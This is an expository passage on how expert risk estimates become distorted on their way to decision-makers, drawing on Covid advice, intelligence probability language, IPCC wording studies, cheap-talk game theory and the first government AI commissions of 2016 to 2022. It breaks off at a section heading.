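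The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), summed up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". It concluded that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the governments had done and failed to do. Its best-known figure, which comes from modelling, is that a lockdown on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. Garden Court North Chambers (2025), lawyers for bereaved families, put that number in the headline of their summary.

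Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, objected that the inquiry had accepted premises without testing them and had not asked why the scientific advisers failed to challenge assumptions that later proved wrong. Heneghan was defending his own advice, but the second complaint is fair. Much of the delay in March came from the scientists' mistaken estimate of how fast the virus was spreading, and early that month they were not pressing Johnson for a lockdown. By the autumn they had better data and gave clearer advice, and more of the delay came from Johnson.

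Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, acknowledged in the inquiry's statement that the leaders had worked under extreme pressure and that often "there was no right answer or good outcome". She recommended open recruitment of experts for SAGE, so that fewer members would come from circles its organisers already knew.

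## Research on how risk claims change on their way up, 1958–2026

When Lewis Strauss wrote to Truman about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, the scientists' estimate of five years had become perhaps two, though nobody had lied. Organisation theorists, intelligence officers, psychologists and economists have since studied how such changes happen. Some happen honestly, when people shorten what they pass on or understand the same word differently. Others happen because advisers want a particular decision. A remedy for one kind can fail against the other. For example, printing a percentage next to the word "likely" helps people understand an honest adviser but doesn't stop another adviser from slanting the advice.

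### Uncertainty absorption

March and Simon (1958) coined the term "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations*. They pointed out that someone who receives a conclusion without the evidence behind it cannot check it and can only decide how much to trust the sender.

In the hypothetical test described earlier, a model broke into an undefended hospital records system in 6 of 20 attempts. That result might pass through four people before reaching a prime minister.

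| Who passes it on | What the next person hears | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Tester, to the institute's director | "It got in on 6 of 20 attempts. Nobody was defending the system." | The logs, including how close the 14 failures came |
| Director, to a ministry official | "It gets into an undefended system about 30% of the time." | The sample size, and with it the range of about 12% to 54% |
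| Official, to the leader's adviser | "It can break into hospital systems, but not reliably." | The 30% and the missing defenders |
| Adviser, to the leader | "It can hack hospitals", or "It isn't reliable enough to worry about" | Everything except the adviser's verdict |

Each person gave a fair summary of what they had heard. New evidence then causes further harm. Suppose the testers repeat the exercise with defenders in place and the model gets in once in 20 attempts. The director sees why the number fell, but the prime minister, who never heard that the first exercise had no defenders, may conclude that the testers got it wrong the first time.

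March and Simon thought organisations needed such summaries, but concluded that whoever summarises the evidence gains influence over the decision, because everybody further along has only the summary to work with. They also expected more of the summarising to happen close to the source when the evidence is complicated and the organisation has no good vocabulary for it. Tests of AI models fit that description well. Few officials will read the transcripts, so the testers, or the company that built the model, determine most of what a leader can later learn. Journalists absorb uncertainty too, as Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, found in 2023 when his hedged remark about "two years" became a headline.

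All this is more theory than measurement. Weick (2019), in *Evolving Reactions*, recalled that March and Simon had hoped to "replace fancy with fact" in the study of organisations, but there are still few facts about how risk claims change on their way up. *Lost in Translation*, a pilot study of World Health Organization policy statements, started from the complaint that little is known about how policymakers treat uncertain or conflicting evidence.

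Passing every doubt upward doesn't solve the problem either. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* argues that most policymakers are more comfortable with single, undisputed numbers, but that a long list of all possible uncertainties would not improve their decisions. It asks scientists to identify which uncertainties matter to the decision at hand. In the hospital case, a minister deciding whether to warn hospitals would probably do the same thing at 12% as at 54%, so the director could drop the range without much harm. The caveat about the missing defenders could reverse the decision, so it has to be passed on at all four steps.

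Someone has to choose which caveats to keep, and that choice is not purely technical. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* describes it as "domesticating" uncertainty, which means highlighting some doubts and ignoring others until what remains is manageable. This involves trading off competing values. A tester who thinks hospitals matter most and one who worries about delay could honestly keep different caveats.

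### Words for probability

Even when nobody shortens a claim, its meaning can change if the speaker and the listener attach different odds to the same word. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recalls how he discovered this by accident. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds this meant. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

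Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, even though the members had argued over the text before agreeing on it. This was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, so Kent wondered whether they had spent five months agreeing on wording without agreeing on what it meant.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. Their first attempt attached odds to 11 phrases, and they gave it up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The second began with the numbers and had five levels:

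| Phrase | Chance | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent left "possible" off his scale. He wanted analysts to use it only for things they could put no odds on, and never to modify it with words like "serious" or "distinct". The scale also has a gap between "almost certainly not", which stops at 12%, and "probably not", which starts at 20%, so an analyst who puts the risk of a disaster at 15% has no phrase to use.

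Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" thought the project gave language a bogus precision. Their best argument was that an analyst may labour over the difference between "probable" and "almost certain" and still meet a reader who takes both to mean "yes". Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. He gave up on printing the chart in every estimate, and a later CIA note to his essay records that his efforts at quantification "did not prevail". They did have some influence, though, since American intelligence agencies now have an official scale that ties such phrases to percentages.

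In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed the meaning of estimative terms at about the time Kent was writing, and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on other terms.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a scale much like Kent's and prints it as a table in its reports. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms that way. They paid 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability its scientists had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and a second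 could also open the table at any time. A third saw the panel's numerical range next to each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Readers without numbers in the text gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median, 33%. Giving readers a table to consult barely helped. Excluding one phrase missing from the panel's guidelines, the ranges they gave fell wholly within those guidelines 13.5% of the time, against 6.1% for readers without the table. Putting numbers in the sentence itself helped more, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the official range, down from 53%.

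The experiment itself may have caused some of the confusion over the negative terms. The researchers rewrote four sentences to balance the design, and three of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" became double negatives, such as one saying that heat waves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. This problem does not affect the result for "very likely".

A much larger study repeated the test in 24 countries. According to Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), it collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, and in every sample people read the terms as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* puts the overall share of people who read the terms as the panel meant them at 27%, rising to 40% when they also saw the numbers. Budescu recommended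 that the panel always print a range beside the word, let authors narrow the range when they know more, and move the category boundaries nearer to ordinary usage, in which "very likely" means a probability well below 90%.

Listeners tend to interpret verbal probabilities as closer to 50% than the speaker meant, which makes a near-certain harm sound doubtful and a remote one sound like a serious prospect. If a scientist tells a minister that an AI model is "very unlikely" to help someone build a weapon, meaning a chance of a few per cent, the minister could take that to mean one in three. Leaving out the number can therefore help advisers who want action as well as those who want none.

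### How Obama heard the odds on bin Laden

Numerical estimates can also be hard to use when advisers disagree. In the spring of 2011 President Barack Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects published accounts of a meeting that March. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most people seemed to be at about 80%, and some were as low as 40% or even 30%.

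Obama later complained of getting "not more certainty but more confusion" and "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". He concluded the odds were about fifty-fifty.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think he could have done better, because a range of probabilities always implies a single figure. They ask the reader to imagine two indistinguishable urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who picks an urn at random and draws one marble has a 60% chance of red. A president who thinks estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable should therefore act on 60%. Acting on a lower figure gives the more pessimistic estimate extra weight. People commonly do this because they dislike betting on odds they don't know, but the president should at least know that he is doing it.

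By the same arithmetic, fifty-fifty looks low for Abbottabad. Suppose ten people were in the room, with one at 95%, six at 80%, and one each at 60%, 40% and 30%. Their average is about 70%. Obama may have had good reasons to trust the sceptics more, since all ten would have been judging much the same evidence and a majority can share a mistake. But if he took their disagreement to mean that nobody knew, he ignored most of what his advisers had told him.

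In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay doubts that Obama was stating odds at all and reads the remark as an admission that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Obama's television interview a week after the raid gives this some support. He called it "a 55-45 situation" and explained that nobody could say "definitively" that bin Laden was in the compound, as quoted in KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). Someone who had worked out a probability would probably not give two different figures for it. If Kay is right, more was lost on the way up, because no number figured in the decision at all.

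The raid went ahead and bin Laden was there, but that does not show who had judged the evidence best. A fifty-fifty chance was enough for Obama to proceed. If the operation had been more dangerous, the difference between 50% and 70% might have determined whether he approved it.

Friedman and Zeckhauser would give a leader a single best estimate and a judgement of how far new information could shift it. Analysts usually express doubt by widening the range, which does little to help a president decide what to do. If he knew that another month of surveillance could move the estimate from 60% to either 20% or 95%, he could see that waiting might be worth the risk. In the hospital example, the director could report "about 30%, and a test against defenders next month could bring it down to 5%". That sentence includes the important caveat and is short enough to be retold several times intact.

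### Advisers who want a different answer

In the work described so far, everyone in the chain is honest. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when an adviser knows more than the leader and wants a somewhat different decision. Economists call their model "cheap talk" because the adviser can say anything without penalty and the leader cannot check it.

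Suppose the true risk from an AI model is a number r between 0 and 1. Before hearing any advice, the leader thinks every value is equally likely. The leader chooses how strict to be, on the same scale, and wants strictness to equal r. The adviser wants it to equal r − 0.05, perhaps because they own shares in the company. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the strictness chosen and the strictness they want. Both know all of this, but only the adviser knows r.

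Even a gap of 0.05 is enough to make any exact figure unbelievable. If the leader believed exact reports, an adviser who knew that r was 0.60 would report 0.55 and get the decision he wanted. The leader, knowing this, would add 0.05 to every report, so the adviser would take off another 0.05, and so on without end.

Vague messages can be credible. If the leader learns only that r lies in some interval, the best response is to act at its midpoint. The adviser will report the interval truthfully as long as, at each boundary, he would be equally happy with the midpoint above and the midpoint below. His ideal at a boundary c is c − 0.05, so c − 0.05 must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Dean (2017) shows in *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes for a game theory course, that with a bias of b, each interval must therefore be narrower than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here.

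If the lowest of three intervals has width w, the widths sum to w + (w − 0.2) + (w − 0.4) = 1, so w is 0.533 and the other two widths are 0.333 and 0.133. With four intervals, w would be 0.55 and the fourth width would be −0.05, which is impossible, so at most three messages can be believed.

| Message | True risk lies between | Leader acts at |
|---|---|---|
| "Low risk" | 0 and 0.533 | 0.267 |
| "Medium risk" | 0.533 and 0.867 | 0.700 |
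| "High risk" | 0.867 and 1 | 0.933 |

The boundary at 0.533 shows that this is consistent. An adviser there would prefer a decision of 0.483, which is 0.217 from both 0.267 and 0.700, so he has no reason to lie in either direction.

A bias of five points makes "low risk" cover a range of 53 points, so a leader who hears it cannot tell a risk of 1% from one of 50%. "High risk" is far more precise, because an adviser who prefers leniency would not say it unless the risk was high. A warning from someone with an interest in reassuring the leader therefore deserves more weight than a reassurance from the same person.

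As the bias grows, the intervals become more unequal until only one is left. With two messages, the interval widths must add up to 1 and differ by 4b, so the upper interval has width (1 − 4b)/2, which reaches zero when b is 0.25. At that bias or above, the adviser's messages carry no information and the leader does best to ignore them, even though the adviser knows the exact answer and agrees with the leader about a good deal.

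In this model, a leader with a slightly biased adviser does better by letting the adviser decide than by keeping the decision. With a bias of 0.05, the leader's typical error (the root mean square) is about 0.29 without advice and about 0.13 with the three messages. If the adviser decided, the error would always be 0.05. Few voters would accept this as a reason to let an investor in AI companies set AI policy, and the result no longer holds once the bias is large.

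Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that, as the theorem predicts, messages become less informative as the two sides' interests diverge. But *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports that senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers relied on them more, than the theory predicts. Average payoffs were still close to the prediction. These results are reassuring about ordinary people, but they also mean that listeners tend to trust a calculating adviser too much.

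The model also assumes that the leader knows the size and direction of the bias. A leader who misjudges either will misread every message. Roger Batzel made a similar assumption when he reasoned that the president's science adviser already knew Edward Teller was an optimist. Teller's other readers did not know to discount his claims.

The adviser in the model also cannot produce any proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an older line of work in which the expert can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Withholding evidence is then informative, because a leader who knows that a company has run a test can ask why it has not shown the result. An evaluation institute moves AI advice closer to this second case, provided that someone near the leader reads the test report itself and not an account of it.

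Finally, the two meet only once, so the adviser has no reputation to protect. An adviser who expects to come back next month has a reason to be accurate today. But concern for reputation can also make advice less accurate. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, cite work by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen in which experts who care only about looking right neglect their own information and repeat what the previous expert said. Scientists on a council might do the same.

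### A second adviser

The obvious remedy for a biased adviser is to add a second one, and Krishna and Morgan asked when this works. In their model, both advisers know the true risk, and their biases are known. The first adviser speaks, the second speaks after hearing the first, and then the leader decides.

If both advisers are biased in the same direction, the leader gains nothing from the more biased one and should listen only to the other. Consulting both can even do harm. In one of the paper's examples, the advisers have biases of 1/40 and 1/9. In the outcome it describes, the leader learns which of four intervals contains the truth, but the widest covers about 66% of the scale. With only the less biased adviser, the leader could still narrow the truth to one of four intervals, but the widest would cover 40%, and the leader's average squared error would be about a third as large.

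If two advisers lean in opposite directions, the leader benefits from hearing both, unless both are extremists, in which case neither conveys anything. Otherwise, the two together reveal the exact truth for some levels of risk. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that letting them answer each other can bring out the truth at every level. An adviser who wants to understate the risk has to consider that a rival knows the same facts and wants the leader to hear them.

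If Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all leaned the same way when they spoke to Trump about the May 2026 order, Krishna and Morgan's model implies that he could learn no more from all three than from the least biased of them alone. But the model assumes that advisers have identical information. A venture capitalist and the head of an AI laboratory may know different things, in which case a second opinion from the same side can be useful.

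Other assumptions change the answer. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a second expert can help even if they are as biased as the first, or more so, and that the leader may prefer experts who lean the same way, so long as the leader can commit to keeping an "element of surprise" about the decision. In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) finds that two advisers can in principle reveal everything when they advise on more than one quantity at a time. A leader could learn about cost from the adviser whose interests match hers on cost, and about security from the other. Decisions on AI have several dimensions, which is a reason to choose advisers whose interests differ in kind, rather than simply an optimist and a pessimist.

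All of these results hold only if the leader knows the biases and reasons without error, which would have been hard for someone in Boris Johnson's position in September 2020.

### What an adviser should do with an opinion

Economists treat the adviser's preference as fixed. Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, asked in *The Honest Broker* (2007) how experts with a preference should behave, and described four roles. The pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in the decision. The science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. The issue advocate argues for one course of action, and the honest broker sets out the available choices for the decision-maker to pick from.

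After the hospital test, a pure scientist would publish the result and go back to the laboratory. An arbiter would tell the minister whether the model could get past a particular firewall. An advocate would urge the minister to block the release. An honest broker would compare blocking the release, releasing the model first to the people who defend hospitals, paying hospitals to repair their systems, and doing nothing.

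Pielke thought the right role depends on the problem. If people share a goal and the science is fairly certain, facts may be enough to settle what to do. Otherwise, more facts will not settle it, and the expert has to choose between advocacy and brokering. He objected to experts who present a political preference as though the science required it, which he called stealth advocacy, but not to those who advocate openly. Lindemann's calculations for Churchill in 1942 came close to stealth advocacy.

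Critics reply that the roles overlap in practice. Nobody can list every option, so a broker influences the choice by drawing up the list, and does so less visibly than an advocate would. An arbiter depends on the minister asking the right question. One person may also play several roles in a single meeting. Pielke partly answered the objection about brokers by arguing that a committee with varied opinions is better suited to brokering than an individual.

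The criticism is right about individuals, but the scheme still helps identify which roles are missing. Truman had plenty of advocates in January 1950 but no honest broker. A leader who hears about AI mainly from executives and campaigners is in a similar position.

### Experiments with politicians and officials

Most of the research so far assumes that leaders would use good evidence if it reached them. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were offered the results of policy evaluations. The mayors were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs after learning them. They valued studies with larger samples more highly, which suggests they had some sense of how strong the evidence was, but they did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

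In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

That is a substantial effect for one piece of information, and it is the best evidence that research can change policy. But the conditions were favourable. The letters were cheap, mayors could order them, hardly anyone opposed them, and the mayors heard the findings directly from people who knew the research rather than through a chain of aides. Advice on frontier AI seldom meets any of these conditions.

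Politicians interpret evidence less well when they already have an opinion. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians information to interpret and found that prior attitudes affected how they read it. The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this, but the politicians relied on their attitudes more when given more evidence. A longer briefing may therefore not help a president who has already made up his mind about regulation.

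Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, also found that the policymakers in their experiments changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to confidence intervals. Inattention to confidence intervals makes uncertainty absorption harder to correct. Even if the range from 12% to 54% reached the prime minister intact after all four steps, he might still take it to mean 30%.

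Research on how officials understand AI in particular has only begun. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Many said they felt underprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. A majority supported government oversight, and support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys. The questions were about what AI would do and how to regulate it, and did not test whether officials could interpret a risk estimate.

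Nobody appears to have published a version of Budescu's experiment in which ministers or their aides read AI evaluation results. They may do better than the volunteers in Illinois, since reading briefings is part of their job. But it was also part of the Danish politicians' job, and by 2026 few people in national politics lacked an opinion on AI.

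## The first government commissions on AI, 2016–2022

In 2016, few politicians had a settled opinion on AI, so the first official bodies to study it had a fair amount of freedom. Government officials wrote the Obama White House's report that year. Many members of two later bodies, one in Washington and one in Brussels, came from companies that made or sold AI, and critics accused both bodies of serving those companies.

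### The Obama reports, 2016

In May 2016 the White House formed a subcommittee of officials, co-chaired by the computer scientist Ed Felten, to follow progress in AI. The subcommittee held five public workshops, collected 161 written responses and published its findings that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). A companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), covered federal research.

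John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, co-signed the report's covering letter, which called it "very unlikely" that machines would match humans' general intelligence in the next 20 years. The forecasts in the report itself were less definite. A footnote gave expert estimates for human-level AI ranging from 2030 to centuries away, and another page cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought it at least 50% likely by 2040.

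The letter and the survey are hard to reconcile. On the climate panel's scale, "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%. A researcher who gave a 50% chance by 2040 could agree with the letter only by assigning more than 40 of those percentage points to 2037 through 2040. The report included the doubts, but a busy president would probably have read only the letter.

The officials had some reason to distrust the survey, since most AI forecasts made between 1950 and 2012 had put human-level AI about 20 years away. They also cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. But such a poor record is a reason to admit ignorance, and it weakens a prediction of "very unlikely" as much as a prediction of "by 2040".

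The council concluded that long-term worries about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on later ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reproduced this passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on super-intelligent machines, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*. He expected the rich to buy greater machine intelligence and use it to get richer, until ordinary people could no longer follow the most important policy debates.

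The council's argument depends on the 20-year forecast, because it assumes a government will have time to change course later. In 2016 officials were more worried about having too little AI. The US government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, said his biggest worry was "that we do not have enough" AI.

### The National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

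In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and asked it how, but not whether, to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for defence and security.

Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and two cabinet secretaries chose the rest, according to the commission's list. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chairman. The other commissioners included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz, who led research at Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, who worked on AI at Google Cloud. Another commissioner, the venture capitalist Gilman Louie, sat on technical advisory boards at Google and Lockheed Martin, Inside Defense reported. When the commission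 began, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

Schmidt also had his own investments. Warren (2022), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to the defence secretary, summarised reporting on these investments by CNBC and the news site Protocol. Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. His venture firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for up to $950 million of work, and Duality Technologies, which won contracts from a Pentagon research agency while Schmidt was chair. He had also personally invested in Beacon, a logistics company that uses AI. He disclosed that stake to the government, but the public did not learn of it until later.

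Warren asked whether Schmidt had received an ethics waiver, written permission to work on official matters despite a disqualifying financial interest. In her letter, she makes a good case that the public should have seen the disclosures, but she does not show that Schmidt broke the law. The $950 million was only a ceiling on payments. The statute she cited covers "particular matters" that affect an official's finances, and advice that the whole government should spend more on AI may be too general to count.

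Another critic, Ben Winters, was a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had sued the commission. Winters (2022) wrote in *Playing Both Sides* that Schmidt's financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than any other commissioner's, and that the government withheld all of it. Some of the holdings Winters listed date from after the commission closed. He also cited a Politico report that Schmidt's philanthropic venture had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in President Joe Biden's science office.

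One investment doesn't fit well with the simple theory that Schmidt's advice followed his money. In 2019, while he was warning publicly about Chinese AI, his private foundation put $17 million into an investment that the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* counts among his ties to that industry. The commission later recommended tighter controls on technology and investment between the United States and China, which could have hurt such an investment.

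### The lawsuit over records and meetings

In September 2019, EPIC asked for the commission's records and access to its meetings. The commission acknowledged the request but did not otherwise respond, and EPIC sued two weeks later. The government argued that the commission was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. McFadden (2019) rejected that argument in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

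The government then changed its position and argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, which must announce its meetings and open them to the public. In June 2020, in its second ruling on the case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god with two faces, and held that both laws applied.

According to EPIC, the commission then held public meetings and gave it thousands of pages of documents. These included an outside group's presentation that described AI policy as a direct contest with China, as the commission's final report later did. That idea was already common in Washington, so the presentation doesn't show where the commissioners got it.

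In March 2021 four commissioners told Congress that they had "operated in a transparent manner" for two years (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, *Joint Written Testimony*, 2021). The commission had published interim reports since 2019, but its meetings had been transparent only for about the last nine months, after the judge's ruling.

### What the commission recommended and what became law

The final report of March 2021 ran to about 750 pages. The commissioners argued mainly that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that Washington was not well enough organised and was spending too little to prevent it. They wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in America's interest. They also supplied draft bills and executive orders to help put their recommendations into effect.

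| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | Senators repeated the figure in 2024, when spending was still far below it |
| About $35 billion for American chip manufacturing | A law that Biden signed in August 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories |
| A new National Technology Foundation | No new agency, but the National Science Foundation opened a technology directorate in 2022 |
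| Shared computing and data for researchers | Congress ordered a task force in January 2021; a bill to authorise the full system was still pending in 2024 |
| Controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, agreed with allies | Biden imposed controls in October 2022; Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023 |
| A White House technology council under the vice president | Biden did not create it |
| A public commitment that only humans can authorise nuclear weapons, and the same from Russia and China | The United States stated this in 2022; Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed it in November 2024 |

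The commission probably added detail and urgency to ideas that already had sponsors, although Schmidt said it had helped to get one bill "modified by $200 billion" and the commission boasted on Twitter of having inspired "hundreds of bills". Peterson (2021), in *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*, reported that Congress had enacted a national AI programme and a first chips law two months before the commission's final report. Some of that legislation drew on the commission's earlier work, since the commissioners thanked Congress for adopting several of their proposals in the previous year's defence act. Peterson also noted that Senator Chuck Schumer first discussed his large research bill at a conference the commission held in 2019. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* attributes a major role in the chips legislation to Schmidt and his proxies, and argues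 that his investments could benefit from it.

Congress was spending a little over $1 billion a year on non-defence AI research, and the commission proposed doubling that every year for five years, to reach $32 billion. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of what laboratories or computers would cost. The Biden administration asked for $1.7 billion for 2022, not far below the commission's first step of $2 billion, but each later step would have added as much as the entire previous year's budget.

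The rule was soon lost. In its own press release, which Warren quoted, the commission wrote of "doubling" federal investment to reach $32 billion, which sounds like a single doubling from $16 billion. In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, four senators led by Schumer, published a policy roadmap that called for "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible. The senators kept the figure from three years earlier without the calculation behind it, and changed it from a target for research to a minimum for "AI innovation". To close the funding gap, they proposed emergency money for a list that included chip design, election offices' readiness for AI and new computers for the agency that polices exports.

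### Did the commission need industry?

Schmidt bluntly defended such arrangements in a television interview in May 2023. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible," he said (Fortune, 2023). He wanted the leading companies to agree on rules among themselves.

He was partly right. Few officials in 2018 had built a modern AI system, and his commission called the shortage of technical talent the greatest obstacle to making the armed forces and intelligence agencies ready for AI. But the commission's members included Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a government-funded centre for space research, and Jason Matheny of Georgetown University, which is evidence against the strong version of his claim. Companies also published much more of their research in those years than they do now, so an outside scientist could follow the field reasonably well.

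Knowing what AI can do is different from knowing how much the public should pay for it. Executives can explain the technology as witnesses without voting on the budget. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were rivals, but they were all biased toward more government spending, like the advisers in Krishna and Morgan's model who share a bias. Their agreement that government should spend much more was therefore weak evidence that it should.

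After the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt, Work and its executive director continued its work through a private body, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Schmidt was still its chairman and main funder in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

### The European expert group and its red lines, 2018–2019

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018 and asked it to write ethics guidelines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, counted four ethicists among the members. More members came from industry than from any other field, and the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia.

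Metzinger described the drafting in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had the job of writing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control. Ala-Pietilä politely asked them to drop the word "non-negotiable". Later, many industry members, and others who wanted a "positive vision", insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". By Metzinger's account, the group deleted three of the lines and weakened the rest.

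The successive texts support his account of the wording. The law firm Freshfields compared a leaked draft with *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence released for comment that December.

| | Leaked draft | Published draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Red Lines for the application of AI" | "Critical concerns raised by AI" | Examples of critical concerns |
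| Force | Uses that "should not happen on EU-territory" | Members "did not reach agreement" on how serious the concerns were | A system should not go ahead in a form for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists |
| Scoring of citizens | A candidate for prohibition | A concern if done without consent | A concern if it violates fundamental rights |

The final wording on scoring is stricter in one respect, because a citizen's consent is no longer enough to make scoring acceptable. But scoring that violates fundamental rights was already unlawful, so companies learned little from the sentence. The group kept more of its position on weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Commission Proposes Ethical Guidelines for AI* (2019) noted that the group's published draft backed the European Parliament's call for "meaningful human control", though supporting a resolution is weaker than setting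 a limit of its own.

The red lines disappeared before the public consultation, so the more than 500 comments it drew did not cause the change. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and listed red lines among the things they were supposed to contain. Times Higher Education reported that he later accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant cultivating ethical debate to delay regulation. But he also called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject", in an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site.

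Other members did not split simply into ethicists and companies. Bergmann worked for a company and helped to write the red lines. Luciano Floridi, another philosopher in the group, defended the guidelines in Nature Machine Intelligence as a clear benchmark for judging AI systems. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, which drew on interviews with several members, sided with Metzinger and blamed industry. The published draft's explanation was that the members disagreed. Both explanations can be true, since a body that works by consensus lets any determined bloc veto its strongest statements.

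There is also an argument for the softer text. The guidelines were voluntary, and the appointed experts had no power to ban anything. In June 2019 the same 52 members asked the European Commission, in their policy recommendations, to ban mass scoring of individuals, and the EU AI Act later prohibited some forms of it. So the softened guidelines did not prevent regulation, contrary to what the theory of ethics washing would predict, although they may have delayed it.

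By 2020 some of the disappointment was with the European Commission rather than the companies. Two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission's plans for AI legislation had ignored its own experts.

### Advanced AI in the three reports

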